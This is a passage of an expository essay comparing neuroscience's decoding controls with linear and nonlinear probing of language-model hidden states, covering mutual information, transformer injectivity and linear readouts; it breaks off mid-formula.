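# Decoder capacity and information in the representation: neuroscience's decoding controls and the probing of language models

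## Decoding from brains and from language models

Neural decoding means predicting something in the outside world, or in a person's mind, from recordings of brain activity. Neuroscientists predict arm movements from motor cortex, choices from prefrontal and parietal cortex, and an animal's position from its hippocampus. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding*, write that researchers do this to steer devices such as robotic arms and to find out what information a brain area carries. Researchers who study language models use much the same method, which they call probing. They train a "probe" to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from the numbers a model computes between input and output. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, call the linear version of this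 method essentially equivalent to the pattern analysis used in brain imaging.

Both fields also have trouble interpreting a high score, because a decoder can predict a variable from the activity for several reasons. The network may have computed the variable, the decoder may have computed it from other information in the activity, or the prediction may rely on an accidental pattern in the data. Neuroscientists met this problem first and developed controls for it. Those controls may not work as well on language models, because the two kinds of data differ in ways that affect the controls.

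### Population activity and hidden states

On each trial of an experiment, electrodes measure the firing rate of each recorded neuron. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, measures one signal per voxel, a small cube of tissue. The numbers from either method form a vector, the *population activity* on that trial. With 400 voxels, each trial is a point in 400-dimensional space. fMRI is coarse. Keller and Eisenmann put a typical voxel at 27 cubic millimetres, so its signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

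A language model starts by cutting its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up a vector for each token, the token embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, leaving out normalization, as

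x(l+1) = x(l) + A(x(l)) + F(x(l) + A(x(l))),

where x(l) is the vector on entering layer l, A is the attention block and F the feed-forward block. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. In Llama-3-8B, a small open model, it has 4,096 entries.

Each block adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector can still encode the original word's identity many layers later, along with whatever the layers have computed about that word.

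In both fields, a *decoder* is a model that learns to predict a variable from recorded activity. A *probe* is a decoder for the hidden states of a language model. An *encoding model* instead predicts the activity from properties of the stimulus. Most current language models are also called "decoder-only transformers", but that use of "decoder" is unrelated.

Experimenters have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that experimenters can record every unit's response to any stimulus, read all the connection weights, and precisely ablate any part of the network. The hidden states are also free of measurement noise.

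### Two kinds of decoder, and the need for held-out data

The simplest decoder is a linear classifier. It multiplies each entry of the activity vector by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the sum with a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0 means "cat", otherwise "dog".

With more than two classes, the decoder computes one weighted sum for each class and picks the class with the largest. Training finds weights that sort the labelled examples correctly, but these weights are easy to misread. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a case with two voxels that pick up the same noise, where only one responds to the difference between the stimuli. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cat adds 1 to voxel 1 and a dog subtracts 1, and that on one trial shared noise adds 3 to both voxels. A dog then gives readings of 2 and 3. Voxel 1 alone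 strongly suggests a cat, but voxel 1 minus voxel 2 is −1, which correctly indicates a dog. The best decoder therefore puts a large negative weight on voxel 2, even though that voxel has no information about cats or dogs.

A linear classifier cannot decode some variables, such as whether exactly one of two neurons is firing. The activity patterns (1,0) and (0,1) count as yes and (0,0) and (1,1) as no, and no choice of weights and threshold separates the two groups. A small neural network can separate them by computing x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ from the neurons' activities x₁ and x₂, setting negative results to zero, and adding the two values. The sum is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This flexibility makes such networks attractive as decoders, but it also means that they can do some of the computing themselves.

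Any decoder with many weights can *overfit*, which is to say that it fits accidents of its training examples. Researchers therefore score it on held-out data that played no part in the training. What exactly they hold out makes a difference. A decoder that tells one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog, on fresh recordings of the same two pictures, has shown only that the two pictures evoke different activity, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out. To say something about cats and dogs it has to succeed on new animals. For a language model the weaker of these tests all but vanishes, since the same text run twice through the same computation gives the same hidden state, and a "fresh recording" is a copy of the training example. (This last point is an inference from how the two systems work, not a published result.)

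### From brain scans to network layers

Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, trained classifiers on the fMRI patterns that pictures of objects evoked in visual cortex. From 20 seconds of data, the classifiers identified which of ten categories a person was looking at with accuracy well above chance, and they did equally well on data from a session more than a week apart. Accuracy was highest when the input included lower visual areas, which handle the early stages of visual processing. This is a reason to doubt that decoding accuracy shows where the brain recognizes objects.

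Two years later Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, decoded a finer feature, the orientation of a striped pattern. Four people viewed eight orientations in 16-second blocks while a scanner recorded activity in their visual cortex. A linear decoder on 400 voxels from the two earliest cortical areas, V1 and V2, predicted the orientation with typical errors of 17.9 to 31.2 degrees, depending on the person, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing. Each person contributed only 160 to 192 trials. A linear decoder with 400 weights can fit almost any labelling of so few trials, so success on the training data would not have shown that the voxels carried information about orientation. Kamitani and Tong always tested the decoder on a scanning run that was not used to train it. In a further experiment, a decoder trained on single patterns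 predicted which of two overlapping patterns a person was attending to. It was right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the image on the screen was the same whichever pattern the person attended to.

Several groups first applied the method to artificial networks in 2016, some of them working on sentences. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied networks that classify images. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer without changing the network, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they measured, with almost no increases between layers. The network's training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly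 separable, but separability increased gradually across the layers.

### What a 95% score leaves open

In a hypothetical case, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through a language model, collects each word's hidden state at a middle layer, and trains a probe to predict the word's part of speech. The probe labels 95% of the words in held-out sentences correctly. The network may have computed the part of speech, the input may already have contained it, the probe may have learned the mapping itself, or the data may have contained a cue that gave away the answer. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same probe.

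Words like "record" can provide evidence that the network, and not just the probe, helps distinguish nouns from verbs. "Record" is a noun in "the record broke" and a verb in "they record songs", but its token embedding is the same in both. Only the surrounding words distinguish the two uses, and the attention blocks bring in information from those words. If a linear probe fails to separate the uses at the embedding but succeeds at the middle layer, the layers in between have added information that distinguishes them.

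Unlike "record", most words keep the same part of speech wherever they occur; "the", for example, is always a determiner. Suppose a table of each word's most common part of speech scores 90% on the same sentences (again an invented figure). Then most of the probe's 95% requires only that the model's representation still identify the word being read. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of several published probe results the input text could explain, using classifiers that see only short sequences of characters and words. On two sets of statements comparing numbers, such a classifier judged truth with 97 to 99% accuracy, so even a perfect probe trained and tested on them would do little better. Kamitani and Tong had addressed the same concern about their striped patterns. They shifted the stripes at random from frame to frame, and their linear method could not read orientation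 from the pixels. It could once the images had passed through orientation filters and a threshold, which roughly imitate neurons in V1. The linearly readable orientation in the scans was therefore not simply a copy of the picture.

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn from its training labels, word by word, that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if nothing in the network groups nouns together. The hidden state only has to identify the word. The probe could learn an arbitrary assignment of labels to words just as well, which is the idea behind the control tasks of later probing work. Kamitani and Tong gave the same reason for using only linear decoders. They argued that a flexible nonlinear decoder could build its own orientation filters from pixel intensities, so its success would reflect the algorithm and not the brain.

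A giveaway is a cue that happens to correlate with the property in one dataset. If every sentence in the collection had the form "the dog chased the cat", a probe could read a word's part of speech from its position. In Garg's clearest case, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98% accuracy, but a text-only classifier reached 92 to 98% on the same conversations. The users were role-played, and the conversations had been written to reveal the attribute. Garg rightly concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. In Kamitani and Tong's study, the possible giveaway was eye movement, since people might move their eyes slightly differently for each orientation and so change activity across the whole visual cortex. Kamitani and Tong showed different patterns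 to the left and right halves of the visual field at once. Eye movements would have affected both hemispheres alike, but decoding from each hemisphere identified the pattern on the opposite side, which is the side it receives, with 96.1% accuracy, and the pattern on its own side with 54.9%, close to chance.

Some probe results pass such checks. Garg also looked at truth probes trained on the number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The text-only classifier fell to 49%, about chance, while the probes reached 97%. Wording learned from the number comparisons doesn't help with translations, so the probes must have picked up something more general.

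Even then, the network may not use the property. Inferring use from decodability follows what critics in neuroscience call the "decoder's dictum". Keller and Eisenmann, for example, describe a classifier that tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and conclude that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers, even when later layers produce a wrong answer. The accuracy supports only the claim that truth can be decoded from layer 12, and other experiments would be needed to show whether any later layer uses it.

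### Choosing a probe for a research goal

Barrett and colleagues had already reviewed methods that the two fields share, such as mapping what single neurons respond to, silencing neurons, and comparing whole networks, but not the design of probes. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) addresses probe design, drawing on neuroscience's longer experience with such models. It defines a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping F between activations X and target features Y, subject to constraints on the form of F. A set of stimuli I evokes the activations in a system, and the target features are defined independently of that system. In the part-of-speech example, I is the sentences, X the hidden states, and Y the grammatical labels, and F might be restricted to weighted sums.

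The definition leaves two choices to the researcher, one of which is the direction of the mapping. A decoder maps the activity X to the features Y and shows whether the features can be predicted from the activity, regardless of what else makes the activity vary. An encoder maps Y to X and shows how much of the variation in the activity the features explain. A feature can be perfectly decodable from a layer yet explain only a small part of the variation in that layer's activity. Nearly all probes of artificial networks up to 2021 were decoders.

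The other choice is *expressivity*, the range of mappings that F may take. With no limit on it, a decoder might recognize objects from the activity of the retina, but this would not show that the retina itself recognizes objects. Ivanova and colleagues found few principled proposals for where to set the limit. They argued that no single answer exists because the limit depends on the researcher's goal, and they set out five such goals.

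| Research goal | Direction | Constraint on the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Feature predictability: can any mapping recover the feature? | Decoder | None |
| Comparing feature sets: which description fits the activity better? | Preferably encoder | None required |
| Guiding causal interventions: which activity should an experimenter alter? | Either | None required |
| Feature usability: could the next stage extract the feature? | Decoder | Should imitate that stage's readout |
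| Emergent structure: has the system organized the feature in a simple way? | Usually decoder | The constraint is the hypothesis itself |

Feature predictability is the least demanding goal, and achieving it supports the weakest conclusions. If distinct inputs keep distinct activations in every layer, a powerful enough probe can decode the same features from all of them, so its success doesn't distinguish one layer from another. Comparisons between feature sets can mislead when the sets differ in size. For example, a list of every letter in a sentence will predict the activity better than a set of grammatical labels, even though it explains less.

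In intervention studies, a probe finds the pattern of activity that an experimenter then removes or changes. Ivanova and colleagues noted that nobody had shown systematically that simpler probes find the causally relevant patterns more often. Even a successful intervention does not show which layers process the information, because removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will hurt the model's performance even if the layers that process it come much later.

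Researchers who choose a linear probe most often do so to test usability, arguing that a downstream neuron or layer takes weighted sums of its inputs. Ivanova and colleagues accepted this only as a reasonable proxy. A neuron's dendrites perform nonlinear computations, and most steps from one layer of a language model to the next are nonlinear too, so a linear probe can miss information that the next stage could extract. The linear restriction needs no such defence when the goal is to find emergent structure. A highly nonlinear network does not have to separate nouns from verbs with a flat boundary, so if it does, that is a finding about the network whether or not the next layer reads it linearly.

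The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and the five goals help a researcher choose a probe more than they help interpret its score. A researcher who asks whether the next layer could use parts of speech has good reason to keep the probe linear. But a linear probe can still read the identity of "the", or a word's position in a set of sentences with the same structure.

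## Information present in the activity

Feature predictability, the least demanding of the goals that Ivanova and colleagues set out, requires only that the activity depend on the variable in some way, however complicated. Information theory measures this dependence in bits, and no later stage of processing can increase it. Researchers in both fields have used this property to question what a decoder's success means.

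### Mutual information

Let T be the variable a researcher wants to decode and R the recorded activity. The entropy of T is the uncertainty about T before anyone looks at the activity,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where the sum runs over the possible values t and p(t) is the probability of each. Two equally likely values give 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows R. *Mutual information* is the difference:

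I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The mutual information between T and R is zero only if they are statistically independent. Its definition does not depend on how hard it is to work out T from R.

Suppose a monkey sees cats and dogs equally often, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which animal it sees. One neuron fires for cats and stays silent for dogs, except on 10% of trials, when it does the opposite. Its response leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits about the animal. A second neuron copies the first, with independent errors on 10% of trials. Its response is wrong when exactly one of the two errors occurs, on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of trials, so it carries 0.32 bits. A third neuron whose only input comes from the second cannot carry more than 0.32 bits, whatever it computes. The *data processing inequality* states the general rule that if a stage computes R′ from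 R alone, with or without added noise, then I(T; R′) ≤ I(T; R). The two sides are equal if the step is reversible.

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a real recording, so researchers cannot calculate its mutual information exactly. A decoder gives them a lower bound. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that reliable decoding on independent data shows that the mutual information is above zero. Failure to decode is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017), which named and criticized the "decoder's dictum", describes a comparison of two recording methods in macaques. Single neurons in certain face-selective areas strongly distinguished one face from another, yet decoders trained on fMRI from the same areas could not tell the faces apart.

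### The retina argument

The retina is neuroscientists' standard example of how little the presence of information can mean. All the information the visual system receives about a scene passes through the ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Ritchie and colleagues quote the neuroscientist David Cox, who wrote that noise in later processing can only reduce the information these cells send. People can name the objects they see, so information about object identity must reach the cortex. By the data processing inequality, the retina must hold at least as much of this information, so a strong enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity.

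The retina does not recognize objects. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) attribute recognition to a cascade of largely feedforward computations that ends in the inferior temporal cortex. Recognition is hard because a single object can cast infinitely many images on the retina, depending on its position, size, pose and lighting (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007). Retinal responses to cats and to dogs are therefore "hopelessly entangled", in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's phrase. An unlimited decoder would still succeed on retinal responses, so its success cannot identify the stage that recognizes objects.

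This conclusion does not depend on anyone having built such a decoder, and Glaser and colleagues present it only as a possibility. But experiments show that retinal activity holds information that simple decoders miss. In *Nonlinear decoding of a complex movie from the mammalian retina*, Botella-Soler, Deny and colleagues (2018) recorded about a hundred neurons in a rat retina during movies of small, randomly moving discs. Nonlinear decoders reconstructed the movies significantly better than linear ones, partly because they could separate firing driven by changes in the light from spontaneous firing. Discs are much simpler than cats and dogs, but the same reasoning applies at later stages of visual processing. Kamitani and Tong had decoded orientation from early visual cortex with a linear method. *What Makes a Pattern?* points out that a nonlinear classifier might decode faces from the same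 voxels, although the neurons there do not explicitly code for faces.

The argument assumes that each stage gets its information about the variable only from the stage before. Ivanova and colleagues write that this holds for many artificial networks and potentially for perceptual brain regions. The assumption fails for variables that arise inside the brain. Kamitani and Tong decoded which pattern a person was attending to from activity in visual cortex. This could not have been decoded from the image, so finding the information in visual cortex was a real discovery.

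### A sentence and its hidden states

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this reasoning to BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. Let S be a sentence, T the part of speech of one of its words, and BERT(S) the sequence of hidden states. BERT computes these from the sentence alone, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context receive the same hidden state. Someone could then in principle recover the sentence from the hidden states, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. They call the assumption mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. In a footnote, they set aside the limited precision of real computers.

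If the hidden states hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, a researcher knows whether the information is there before training any probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure how much parts of speech depend on context, which is a fact about the language and not about BERT. They also recommend always using the most accurate probe one can train, however complex, because it gives the highest lower bound on that information. Glaser and colleagues give neuroscientists similar advice for cases where the form of the information does not matter.

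A year earlier, John Hewitt and Percy Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy" because, on their definition, a probe that learns to predict a property T from a representation R is extracting the information R holds about T.

Their measurements show how far a real probe can be from a perfect one. They trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from multilingual BERT and, for comparison, from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. The lower bound on the information in each representation is the entropy of the labels minus the probe's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gives the correct label.

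| Language | Entropy of the labels | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Lower bound, BERT | Lower bound, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 3.38 | 3.22 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.71 | 2.44 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 2.81 | 2.88 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 2.67 | 2.80 |

*All values are in bits.*

In Basque and Turkish, the fastText probe did better than the BERT probe. But under the uniqueness assumption, BERT's hidden states cannot hold less information than fastText vectors, because the states identify the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the mapping from a finite training set.

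### The probe's own error

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question by writing out what the loss contains:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is the true probability of each label given the hidden state, and q is the probability the probe assigns. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the probe's own error, measured as the average number of bits lost because q differs from p. It is never negative.

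Suppose the labels have an entropy of 1 bit. One representation holds 0.6 bits about them, and its probe has an error of 0.1, so the loss is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. Another holds 0.9 bits, but its probe has an error of 0.4, so the loss is again 0.5. The loss therefore depends on both the representation and the probe. Zhu and Rudzicz defend this distinction against the charge that it is a false dichotomy. It matters most when comparing representations. In Basque, for example, the error of the BERT probe must exceed that of the fastText probe by at least the size of the reversal.

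They go too far, however, in treating a rich representation and a probe that learns the task as two separate ways to get a low loss. Since the error term cannot be negative, the loss cannot fall below H(T) − I(T; R). If the representation had no information about the labels, even a perfect probe would have a loss of 1 bit, the same as guessing. A low loss on held-out data therefore shows that the information is present, but not how much the probe had to learn to extract it.

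The formula cannot separate the terms in practice, because calculating the probe's error requires knowing p. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore recommend comparing the probe's loss with that of a control that uses either random labels or random representations. They find the two methods nearly equivalent.

If every layer holds the same information about T, the first two terms are the same for every layer, so layers differ in loss only through the probe's error. A curve of probe loss across layers then shows only how well this kind of probe, with this much training data, can learn the mapping from each layer to T. This follows from combining the two papers, though neither states it. Pimentel and colleagues come close when they concede that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, but they add that ease of extraction is hard to define and leave the definition to others.

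The equality applies to the whole sequence of hidden states. A single token's state can still gain information from one layer to the next, as with "record".

### Do different texts always give different hidden states?

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that hidden states are unique, and there was some reason to doubt this. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's linear maps, normalization and attention can each send different inputs to the same output. The model is therefore not invertible over arbitrary input vectors. But a language model receives only the vectors that correspond to texts, and it may still be one-to-one, or *injective*, on those inputs.

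*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer gives any two different prompts different final-layer states at their last token. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, parameters initialized at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every component is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near each point. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU are analytic.

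The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is also analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case with one example of parameters that separate the prompts, in which an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of producing a collision. Training does not produce collisions either, because each step can stretch and bend the space of parameters but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. Someone could still create a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

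The theorem does not cover the limited-precision numbers that real models use, so experiments matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Models with weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits had none either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions, but longer contexts and aggressive compression could substantially shrink the separation between the hardest-to-distinguish prompts.

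Beyond some length, different prompts must sometimes produce the same hidden state. This follows from a count that is not a published result. A hidden state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A token from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and the limit applies to a single state, not to the whole sequence of states, which grows with the text. The practical conclusion still holds for ordinary text.

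Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state, then do the same for each later token. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the states at all positions in a layer. The last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output, under the same assumptions. The next-token probabilities would then identify the entire prompt, even though the model has finished its computation by that point.

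Nikolaou and colleagues infer from all this that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true only of information in the text so far. In "I saw her duck", the last word is a verb if the sentence continues "under the table" and a noun if it continues "and its ducklings". A decoder-only model computes the same hidden state for "duck" in both cases, so no probe of that state can distinguish them. Likewise, a hidden state cannot contain more information about a user's age than the user's words do.

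### Noise and an encrypted answer

In a brain, the same picture evokes different activity each time, and noise can destroy information for good. A region may therefore not carry a given variable, and it is often difficult to tell whether it does. Pooling many neurons averages out only the noise they do not share, and experimenters record only some of the neurons. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when a decoder makes errors, it is often unclear whether the neural code or the measurement caused them. The measurement can even reverse which of two regions appears to carry more information about a variable. Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI study that decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, although V5/MT+ is the area specialized for motion.

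In a noiseless model, a decoder can tell any two different hidden states apart every time, however close they are. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states of the closest pair of prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer. Without noise, those states still carry 1 bit about which of the two prompts the model received. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 disturbed the states along the line between them, the best possible decoder would identify the prompt correctly only 52% of the time.

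Noise also limits how badly scrambled a code can be, as a simple cipher shows. Suppose a system stores a yes-or-no answer in two binary entries, a random key and an encrypted copy of the answer. The copy matches the answer if the key is 0 and is flipped if the key is 1. Either entry alone holds 0 bits about the answer. Together they hold 1 bit, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1, the pattern that defeats a linear classifier. If each entry is wrong on 10% of trials, the decoded answer is wrong on 18%, and only 0.32 bits remain. Spread the answer over ten entries, so that it is "yes" when an odd number of them are 1, and the same noise leaves about 0.008 bits. Without noise, the ten entries still hold the full bit. Successful decoding from a brain is thus some evidence against a code as scrambled as this one, while the presence of information in a noiseless model is no such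 evidence. (This comparison is an inference from the arithmetic, not a published result.)

A modern cipher maximizes the gap between the information present in the activity and the information a probe can recover. Suppose a prompt contains a public key and a yes-or-no message, padded with random characters and encrypted with that key. Only one answer fits the encrypted text, so the prompt determines the answer, and so does any hidden state that identifies the prompt. If both answers are equally likely, the mutual information between the hidden state and the answer is 1 bit. An unlimited decoder could find the answer by trying every possible padding. But if the cipher is sound, no probe that anyone could actually train would do better than guessing, and the researcher's lower bound on the mutual information would be zero. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about mathematics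 problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. A question with a single correct answer already contains that answer in the information-theoretic sense, so what matters is whether the model can compute it.

The injectivity proof covers networks at initialization, so an untrained model's hidden state would also contain the full bit about the encrypted answer. The mutual information would still be 1 bit if training, or access to the private key, enabled the model to decrypt the message and write the answer into a single entry of its hidden state.

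## Information a simple readout can use

Mutual information does not measure the work a network does to turn an encrypted answer into a plain one. To detect this work, neuroscientists usually limit the decoder to a weighted sum and a threshold. Information that such a decoder can extract is *linearly readable*, which neuroscientists call "explicit".

### A neuron as a linear decoder

In the simplest model of a neuron, each input is weighted by the strength of its synapse, and the neuron fires when the total is high enough. A linear classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum. So if a linear decoder can tell cats from dogs by the activity of a brain area, a single neuron with suitable synapses could do so directly from that activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas credit this argument to DiCarlo and Cox (2007), whose *Untangling invariant object recognition* treated recognition as a problem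 of the format of population activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas accept that a linear decoder misses information in more complicated formats, but they consider this partly a strength, because successful decoding then reveals something about the format.

Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to reading in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*. Earlier researchers had taught baboons to tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings by their spelling. Rajalingham and colleagues asked whether a monkey's visual cortex already contains the information this task needs before any training with letters. They recorded from four untrained macaques, with electrodes in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex and in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. The macaques saw 308 words and 308 nonsense strings and earned rewards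 only for keeping their eyes still. The researchers then trained a linear decoder to separate words from nonsense on 90% of the strings and tested it on the rest.

The decoder classified 76% of new strings correctly using 510 recording sites in IT, compared with 57% using 277 sites in V4. The median baboon scored 72%. About 250 randomly chosen IT sites were enough to match the baboons, so the smaller number of V4 sites does not explain the difference. Across groups of strings, the IT decoder's accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with the baboons' accuracy, compared with 0.11 for V4. The median correlation between one baboon and the rest was 0.67. No single IT site separated words from nonsense well, so the decoder depended on combining many sites.

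Because V4 supplies most of IT's input, V4 as a whole should hold roughly as much information about the strings as IT does. The format of that information is probably what differs between the two areas. The macaques had no reason to tell words from nonsense. A downstream neuron could learn to do so from their IT activity, but this isn't evidence that any neuron had learned it.

That downstream neuron is also hypothetical in a stronger sense, because the 510 sites came from four different brains and no real neuron receives input from all of them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the argument conditional on a neuron that receives "a sufficient portion of the pattern", and a decoding study rarely shows that such a neuron exists. Recording more of the brain does not establish this either. Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C.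 elegans*, recorded most of the 188 neurons in the head of a small worm. In their main example, a linear decoder explained 76% of the variance in the worm's velocity, compared with 43% for the best single neuron. They concluded only that the decoder's strategy "may also be available to the brain".

Real neurons can also do more than compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Ivanova and colleagues had pointed to nonlinear computations in dendrites, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas mention another simple readout that a single neuron could implement, which responds most when the inputs are close to one preferred pattern. Such a neuron can pick out a cluster of patterns surrounded by other patterns, which no threshold on a weighted sum can do. A linear decoder may therefore overestimate how much of the population a neuron receives input from and underestimate what the neuron can compute from that input.

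### What reads a hidden state

In a transformer, researchers know exactly which components read a hidden state and with what weights. The following comparison of those components with a linear probe is an inference from the architecture, not a published result.

Before a block reads a hidden state, a normalization step rescales it. In Llama models, this step divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies each by a learned constant. The division turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13). A probe on the raw states could separate these two with a threshold, but the block could not. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by probing the normalized state. The original size still matters somewhat, because it affects how far the vector can turn when the next block adds its output.

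An attention block multiplies the normalized state by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The values are what the block moves between tokens. One attention head adds to token i the vector

Σ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the normalized state of token j, W_V and W_O are fixed matrices, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. For given shares, this is a weighted sum of the states, so a linear probe is a fair model of what a head can copy. But each head in Llama-3-8B takes only 128 weighted sums of the 4,096 entries. A probe may rely on a direction that a particular head ignores, just as a decoder may rely on cells that a particular neuron does not receive.

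The queries and keys set the shares of attention, and a linear model does not describe this step. Each query and key is a set of weighted sums of a token's state, but the head multiplies queries by keys to get the attention scores. When a token attends to itself, the score can include the product of two entries of the same state. If each entry is +1 or −1, the product is +1 when the entries are equal and −1 when they differ. No linear probe can read whether they are equal from the two entries alone.

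In the simplest feed-forward block, each unit takes a weighted sum of the normalized state, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Llama's units instead multiply two weighted sums together. One simple unit is the closest thing in a transformer to the neuroscientists' downstream neuron. But the block adds up the outputs of thousands of units, and two units are enough to detect when exactly one of two inputs is active. A linear probe can therefore fail on information that the next block can extract.

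After the last layer and a final normalization, the *unembedding* computes one weighted sum for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the largest sum is the most likely next token. This is a linear classifier, so the case that a linear probe imitates the model's own readout is strongest at the final hidden state.

### Why linear readouts often work

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, start from two of these linear readers, the value path and the unembedding. They call a feature "communicable" if it occurs in more than one context and a linear reader can recover it. They prove that the part of the hidden state relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace in every context. This follows because, if the reader computes w · h from a hidden state h, hidden states from two contexts that give the same output can differ only in directions orthogonal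 to w. Because linear readability is part of the definition of a communicable feature, the theorem cannot show that most of what a model uses is linear. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features acting through queries and keys may be an exception.

Their experiments add some support. In Llama-3-8B, they used directions taken from the names of five countries to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", with no training. The best attention head was right 83% of the time. With six emotions, the best head was right only 52% of the time.

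They also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear unembedding. That network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. From some other random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. The gap between network and probe could not have arisen with an ordinary unembedding, which would itself have been a linear classifier with 95% accuracy. This argument covers only the final hidden state. Earlier states pass through later feed-forward blocks, which are nonlinear networks much like the replacement readout, so the experiment is a reason for caution about linear probes at middle layers.

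### The model's own reader against a trained probe

Even at the final state, a probe and the unembedding can disagree, since they have the same form but different weights. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, compared them during the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". It does so when

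h · (w_are − w_is) > 0,

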